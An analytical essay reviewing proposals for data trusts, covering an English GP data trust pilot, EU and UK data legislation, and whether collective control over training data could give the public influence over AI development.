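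The sample was small and unusually well informed. Participants in the focus groups came through a Patients Association newsletter, and at least ten had professional or voluntary roles connected with health care. Such a study is a good way to find out why people object, but it cannot show how many of the three million would opt back in if a trust existed, which a government would need to know before paying for one.

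### A charity instead of a trust

The team aimed only to work out what a working trust would need, not to set one up. Redhead and colleagues depart from the chapter by recommending a charitable incorporated organisation, a type of body that English law has offered since 2013. Unlike a traditional trust, it is a legal person, so it can hold property and sign contracts in its own name. They reject an ordinary company because its directors owe their duties to the company itself, and they think the many contracts involved would be hard to manage through an unincorporated charitable trust.

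Under the form of charity they prefer, voting members can appoint and remove trustees, amend the constitution and close the organisation down. The chapter leaves such votes optional. Members could include patients, GPs and medical charities, and could sit with trustees on committees that approve researchers and set fees. The charity might charge drug companies more than universities, or exclude the companies from membership.

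In exchange, the patients who contributed records would give up having trustees who owed loyalty specifically to them. A charity has to serve the public, so its trustees would owe their loyalty to a class of beneficiaries as wide as everyone with a stake in the NHS. Contributing records and becoming a voting member would be separate, so a person could do either without the other. If most contributors opposed a project that would clearly benefit public health, trustees of the kind that Delacroix and Lawrence describe could refuse it on their behalf. The charity's trustees would have to ask whether refusing served its purposes. They might still refuse, since losing patients' confidence would harm research, but the contributors' opposition would not be enough on its own.

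The charity would still face two practical problems. Each GP practice is a data controller, so the charity would need the cooperation of a great many of them, and some had advised all their patients to opt out. It would also need a regulator. Redhead and colleagues doubt that the Charity Commission has the resources to supervise such a large and complex body, and they expect that patients would object to NHS England, which absorbed NHS Digital, as the regulator because of what happened in 2021.

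In a second phase, the Manchester team built a prototype dashboard on which patients could choose the types of research they would support and later see what each project had achieved. The team had found that people disliked having to share all their data or none. Bowden, Devaney and Cunningham describe how members of useMYdata, a patient group, tested the prototype in two focus groups. The testers supported it, but doubted that most people knew enough to use it well. For instance, someone might refuse all sharing for fear that insurers would get the data, unaware of the safeguards against this. The team concluded that the country would need a vast public education campaign, starting in schools.

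That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the original purpose of trustees, which was to spare people such choices. Patients evidently want some direct control as well as a loyal representative. A trust could offer both, with trustees setting sensible defaults for people who prefer not to choose. Nobody has yet tested that combination on the patients who opted out.

No GP data trust was operating by July 2026, when the University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Projects* still described the analysis as continuing. The government had meanwhile chosen a more centralised route. In April 2025, it and the Wellcome Trust announced up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service to give researchers a single point of access to NHS data. Under the chapter's classification, the service is a public databank.

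### Can people hand their rights to a trustee?

The chapter closes with three questions for governments. The first is whether new laws are needed so that people can authorize a trustee to use their data rights, and can take their data or rights with them when they change trusts. Europe has partly answered this question.

The Data Governance Act, which has applied across the European Union since September 2023, regulates data intermediaries, which connect people who have data with those who want to use it. As the European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains in *Mapping the landscape of data intermediaries*, the act's definition includes services that help people exercise their rights over personal data. The act also recognises non-profit "data altruism organisations", through which people give data without payment for purposes such as health research. An intermediary must notify the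 authorities, may not use the data for its own ends, and must act in people's best interests when it helps them exercise their rights. It must also take steps to make its systems work with those of other intermediaries, which should make it easier for people to leave. These duties resemble those of a data trustee, but the act does not create trusts, and its preamble states that people cannot waive their rights under the GDPR.

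Two other laws are more useful to a trustee day to day. Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to give any third party a user authorises free, continuous, real-time access to that user's data. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, does something similar for connected devices. If Nadia lived in the European Union, someone acting on her behalf could ask the maker of her fitness tracker to send the tracker's data to a third party, in real time where technically feasible. Delacroix and Lawrence had said that trusts would need access this fast. But the Data Act generally excludes scores and other conclusions the maker worked out from the data, and neither law gives a trustee a general power to demand erasure.

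In November 2025 the Commission proposed looser rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a slimmer version into the Data Act. Registration as an intermediary would become voluntary. A company that also sold other services would no longer have to put its intermediary in a separate legal entity, as long as it kept the two functionally separate. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree before the changes could take effect. The changes might encourage more organisations to try running an intermediary, while somewhat weakening the independence that the chapter treats as essential.

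Britain left the European Union before these laws were passed and has no equivalent of the Data Governance Act. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create "smart data" schemes, in which businesses must pass customers' data to third parties whom the customers authorise. Ministers must first make regulations for each sector, so the act can give trustees access to data only one industry at a time, and it creates no general right to appoint them.

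### Trusts across borders

The second question, about jurisdiction, has been answered much less fully. The Aapti Institute compared 11 jurisdictions for GPAI and found that they differed both in the data rights people have and in what a fiduciary duty requires. It also found that people often could not use rights they had on paper. A trust with members in several countries would therefore hold different powers for members in each country.

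Countries without trust law may have no legal rules for dealing with a trustee. The Hague Trusts Convention of 1985 helps somewhat, because states that have joined it recognise trusts created under another state's law. But Germany has not joined, and recognising a trust would not determine which data rights its members have. Data trusts may face legal obstacles even in countries with a long tradition of trusts. According to an article excerpted by The Living Library, American trust law cannot accommodate a single kind of trust for everything that people call data, from personal information to trade secrets.

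The European Union's Data Governance Act deals with one part of the problem. It requires an intermediary based elsewhere to appoint a legal representative in the Union if it offers services there, so regulators have someone to pursue. This doesn't help a member whose data is held by a company outside the Union.

### Who would be the trustees?

Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery hoped that data trustees would become a new profession, as doctors and lawyers did in earlier centuries, and their third question is what policies and institutions would support it. There is little sign of such a profession. The Data Governance Act regulates organisations but sets no qualifications for the people who run them. The closest role is the "data steward", which the Joint Research Centre mentions as a developing professional practice, but a steward may work for the organisation that holds the data and owe no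 special loyalty to the people the data is about.

The GP pilot's proposal would rely on charity trustees, who are normally unpaid volunteers. They could employ professional staff, and English law expects more of a trustee who has relevant expertise, but this arrangement would still differ greatly from a licensed profession whose members can lose the right to practise.

Professional trustees would also need an income. The Joint Research Centre regards funding as one of the main obstacles for all data intermediaries. An intermediary has to attract both the people with data and those who want it, and people may value the service but not be willing to pay much for it. It could earn more by favouring whoever pays the most, but then it would no longer be neutral. It could instead rely on donations, as Wikipedia does, but few organisations raise money on that scale. The Data Trusts Initiative's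 three pilots all depended on grants.

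## Would control over data give the public control over AI?

Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery never set out their inference from data to AI in one place, but it has four steps:

1. AI depends on data.
2. Whoever sets the terms of data use therefore influences what AI systems are optimised for.
3. People who pool their data rights can set those terms.
4. Data trusts, which pool data rights, therefore help to democratise AI.

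Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery argue for the first step by describing how machine learning works, and for the third by citing the value of data in bulk and the example of the land societies. They assume the second. Near the end, they ask what AI systems are optimised for and who decides whether that is desirable, then call data governance "a lever to reshape the underpinnings of technology development". But they don't explain how conditions on the use of someone's records would change what a system does. They expect trusts to complement regulation rather than replace it, so the second step need not hold in every case, but it does have to hold for AI that matters.

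### The kind of AI the argument fits

Step 2 is plausible for the AI that the chapter describes, which makes narrow predictions from large collections of data, often about people. The data must include the outcomes that such a system learns to predict. The insurer that wanted Nadia's fitness records cannot train a model to predict heart attacks without records of who had one. Trustees who withhold those records, or release them only for research, decide to some extent what the model is for.

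This connection is much weaker in general-purpose models. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection, and this objective is the same whatever the text is about. The developer later shapes the model's behaviour with worked examples, human ratings and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. Removing one group's data may change the model's information about that group, but it hardly changes the model's purpose.

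The data has changed too. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) described collections of trillions of text fragments, gathered largely from the public internet, along with ratings from paid annotators. Developers now also buy material. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) cites a survey of content-licensing deals and a press report on Mercor, which connects AI laboratories with specialists who help train models. Mercor was reportedly seeking investment at a $10 billion valuation. Models also produce some training data, which developers call synthetic data.

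A trust built on the GDPR's data rights could reach some of these sources much more easily than others.

| Training data | What a trust could do with members' data rights |
|---|---|
| Users' conversations with a chatbot | Obtain copies, move them to a competitor and often demand deletion or object to training |
| Public web text | Object or seek deletion where the text is about a member; nothing over the rest |
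| Licensed books and journalism | Very little, since publishers or authors hold the copyright and negotiate |
| Work by paid specialists | Little, since contracts usually give the work to the buyer |
| Synthetic data | Almost nothing, unless it reveals facts about a member |

Even where a right applies, people may exercise it too late to affect a model. A developer can delete someone's posts from a dataset, but a model already trained on them stays the same until the developer retrains or alters it. Chan and colleagues describe methods for removing the influence of individual records as still developing.

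The trust's best claim is to users' own conversations, and companies are trying to secure the right to train on them. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes a tendency for companies to revise their terms of service so that users have to accept training on their data. Trustees could contest such a change for all their members at once, which is close to what the chapter proposes.

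### What a refusal would cost a company

Whether a company would give way depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose a video service has 50 million users and makes £10 profit from each per year. It trains its recommendation system on their viewing records, and the system's error rate is proportional to n^−0.1, where n is the number of users whose records it has. The numbers are invented, but diminishing returns like these are common in machine learning.

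If one person withdraws her records, the error rate rises by about 0.0000002 per cent, which nobody will notice. If a trust withdraws the records of 10 million members, a fifth of the users, the error rate rises by 0.8^−0.1 − 1, or about 2.3 per cent. If this costs the company 1 per cent of its profit, or £5 million a year, the trustees would get a meeting with the company, which no single user could, but the company might well decide to accept the loss.

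The members could do twenty times as much damage by cancelling their accounts, which would cost the company £100 million a year. In this example, most of the trust's bargaining power comes from its members being customers rather than from their data. When a developer trains on text from the public web, the people who wrote it may not be customers who could leave.

The trustees could also help a competitor. A competitor with a million users would start with an error rate about 48 per cent higher than the large service's. If the trust moved its members' records to the competitor and the large service deleted its copies, the gap would shrink to about 14 per cent. Vincent and Hecht (2021) proposed this tactic and tested it in simulations in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* It suits a data trust well because the trustees' proposed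 role in the chapter includes moving data between organisations.

The example treats all records as equally useful, which understates what some small groups could achieve. Ten thousand patients could stop a company from building a good diagnostic tool for a rare disease if they were nearly everyone who had it. *Data Leverage* (2020) suggests that organisers recruit heavy users, whose records have a disproportionate effect, and concentrate on one genre of film.

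### Experiments with withholding data

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated users withholding their data from recommendation systems, under many conditions and in combination with ordinary boycotts. They concluded that such strikes could work, and that users have more power over technology companies than over other companies. But Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* reported that a strike against Netflix would need 30 per cent of its users, then about 55 million people. The NHS opt-outs in England involved a far smaller share of patients, even after a national controversy.

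Strikers also have to keep going. In *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (MIT Technology Review, 2021), the researcher Ali Alkhatib said it is hard to get people to follow through, especially when they use a service for a few seconds and do not see themselves as a community. This is a good argument for data trusts, because trustees with a continuing mandate could keep up the pressure without constant effort from members.

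Later experiments are closer to today's AI. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Dongyang Fan and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards, with and without the content that websites had asked crawlers not to collect for training. As of January 2025, leaving it out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge. Performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the researchers excluded major publishers.

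The website owners who withheld data in this case control far more text than most individuals do. If their combined refusal barely affects a model's general knowledge, a trust holding its members' scattered posts is unlikely to have more effect. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* similarly warns that publishers may have little bargaining power if AI companies can do without licences. The biomedical result is more encouraging for trusts, because it suggests that a refusal matters more where substitutes are scarce. A patients' trust is therefore more promising than a general trust for internet users.

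Users can also influence a system by changing their data, an approach called algorithmic collective action, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) places alongside data strikes. In 2024, Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner tested it on a music streaming service's recommendation model by simulating fans who inserted a chosen song at particular points in their playlists. Groups controlling less than 0.01 per cent of the training data could increase recommendations of the song dozens of times over, with negligible harm to the system's overall performance. Such a small group could never win a data strike, but promoting a song is much easier than changing what a company optimises for. Trustees who altered members' medical records in this way would also ruin the records for research.

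### The objection from computing power and algorithms

Even a trust with a strong hold on data would not control the algorithms and computing power that AI developers also need, and recent progress seems to have depended heavily on both. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The acceleration, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024, roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason at length and with more emphasis on reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check many answers, so a model learns much from its own attempts, which no data subject can withhold.

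Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers use computing power to find better algorithms as well as to train the final model.

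Anthropic's proposals for public monitoring offer some support for the same conclusion. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. None of the three is a measure of data. This is weak evidence about data's importance, since the company chose the measures to track the speed of development, but it shows what a developer thinks the public should monitor.

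This evidence doesn't refute step 1, since models still learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress is better selection of data. But an essential input gives power only to someone who can withhold it, and data is hard to withhold because it is easy to copy and often replaceable. Advanced chips are hard to copy or replace. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, draws on earlier research to explain that computing power is easier to govern because authorities can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because a few companies control its manufacture. A government could limit a developer more effectively by restricting its chips than by encouraging its users to join data trusts.

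### A public trust for training data

Chan and colleagues proposed a national data trust to control the material that general-purpose models use. A board would run the trust on the public's behalf. The trust would collect internet text and images and license them to commercial developers for a share of revenue. It would also seek annotators' ratings and the private user data held by large platforms. Because Chan and colleagues expected few people to volunteer their data, they considered making the transfer compulsory.

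Their proposal supplies a mechanism that the chapter lacks. The trust's licence could require a developer to submit to audits or to limit how people access the finished model. It could also direct royalties to artists and others whose work was used in training. Such conditions would turn control over data into some control over AI, including models whose purpose the data does not determine.

A developer could evade the conditions by collecting the same text itself, so Chan and colleagues devised checks. The trust would hide markers in its data that should later show up in the model's answers. Inspectors would retrain parts of the model from saved stages to confirm which data the developer had used, and would then check that the model on sale was the one they had inspected. Chan and colleagues do not know whether any method of marking meets all their requirements, and they say that if only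 the developer has the finished model's parameters, the trust can do little to verify it.

Chan and colleagues also thought a complete ban on collecting web data was infeasible, and suggested requiring the trust's authorisation for commercial training on such data. The trust would then depend on legislation and on regulators willing to enforce it. This legal backing would make it more powerful than the chapter's voluntary trusts, but it would be much less bottom-up, because people would influence it mainly through the legislature it reported to. Chan and colleagues left most details of its governance for later, and warned that companies or the government might capture it.

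Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery expected synthetic data to reduce the trust's bargaining power over time, which was a reason to set it up early. They concluded that a trust alone would not give the public enough democratic oversight of AI, and called for more democratic control over computing power as well. Developments since 2023 have made both points more urgent.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes a less centralised version, in which industries and communities that produce information form joint ventures to pool it and negotiate with AI companies. These ventures could offer whole archives or bodies of specialist knowledge, which are harder to replace than one person's posts. The main obstacle is competition law, because regulators might treat joint bargaining as a cartel. The ventures would also need a way to stop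 developers from using the material without a deal.

Delacroix's later work extends the argument beyond personal data. *Sustainable Data Rivers?* (2024), her essay on generative AI, treats the data behind these systems as an ecosystem that needs rebalancing. Chan and colleagues had a similar worry that people who ask a chatbot stop visiting the websites it learned from, so those sites lose income and contributors. This gives writers and online communities a reason to demand a say even when their privacy is not at stake. But a community that stops publishing gains bargaining power slowly, because it deprives only future models of its work, while existing models keep what they have learned.

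### Collective control in 2026

Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, worked with three organisations representing people with dwarfism or impaired vision, groups that image generators often portray badly. Each organisation was assembling 400 annotated photographs for training and testing AI. The researchers interviewed the three project leads, taught them the basics of licensing in a 90-minute webinar, then helped each write a licence. The leads could adapt standard Creative Commons terms, for example by forbidding surveillance or pornography or requiring respectful representation.

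Their case supports a version of step 2 that the chapter barely considers, in which communities want developers to use their data. Good pictures of these communities are scarce, and better ones might lead to better portrayals. The communities used copyright licences and organisations that their members already knew, rather than a trust. But the study does not test whether any image generator improved. The participants also worried about how they would detect misuse and enforce the terms, and a small charity that found its photographs in a commercial model would still have to pay a lawyer.

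Garrido-Merchán treats data trusts as one of several kinds of shared institution for AI, which cover data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy. Communities that share only one of these remain exposed, because a company can take control through another. A data cooperative, for example, may govern its members' records well and still have to rent computing power from the companies it hoped to restrain. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, avoided this dependence because an open scientific collaboration trained it on a public supercomputer. Garrido-Merchán's ratings of how developed these institutions are rest on judgement, but the argument about dependence is convincing, and it makes the chapter's solution one part of a much larger project.

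That project would need investors who accept that funding it would not give them control. In *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), Garrido-Merchán proposes rules under which companies and governments could fund shared AI infrastructure without gaining votes in proportion to their funding. The rules would not stop a dominant supplier from threatening to withdraw. The only protection is having alternative suppliers, which Garrido-Merchán concedes may be impossible at present for chip manufacture.

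In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) approach the problem through social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine conflicting preferences. They identify eight points at which people could make collective decisions about an AI system, from whether to build it at all to decisions after its release. Choosing the data and choosing the training objective are separate points. This separation shows the gap in step 2, since people could agree on every record in a dataset and still have no vote on what the developer optimises for.

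Bachmann and colleagues' proposal for data goes further than the chapter's. They want everyone affected by a system to decide together which kinds of data it may use, while each person still decides about their own records. For instance, each person could propose a mix of sources, and a voting rule would combine the proposals into a single target for the dataset. Someone who contributed no data but might lose a job to the system would have a say, which they would not have in a trust limited to its members. Before a system that screens job applications is released, the people affected could also set a limit on how much bias they would accept, perhaps by taking the median of their answers so that extreme votes had little effect.

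These procedures would connect public preferences to AI much more directly than a data trust does. However, Bachmann and colleagues propose no institution to run them and no way to make a company obey the result, whereas a data trust at least controls data the company may want.
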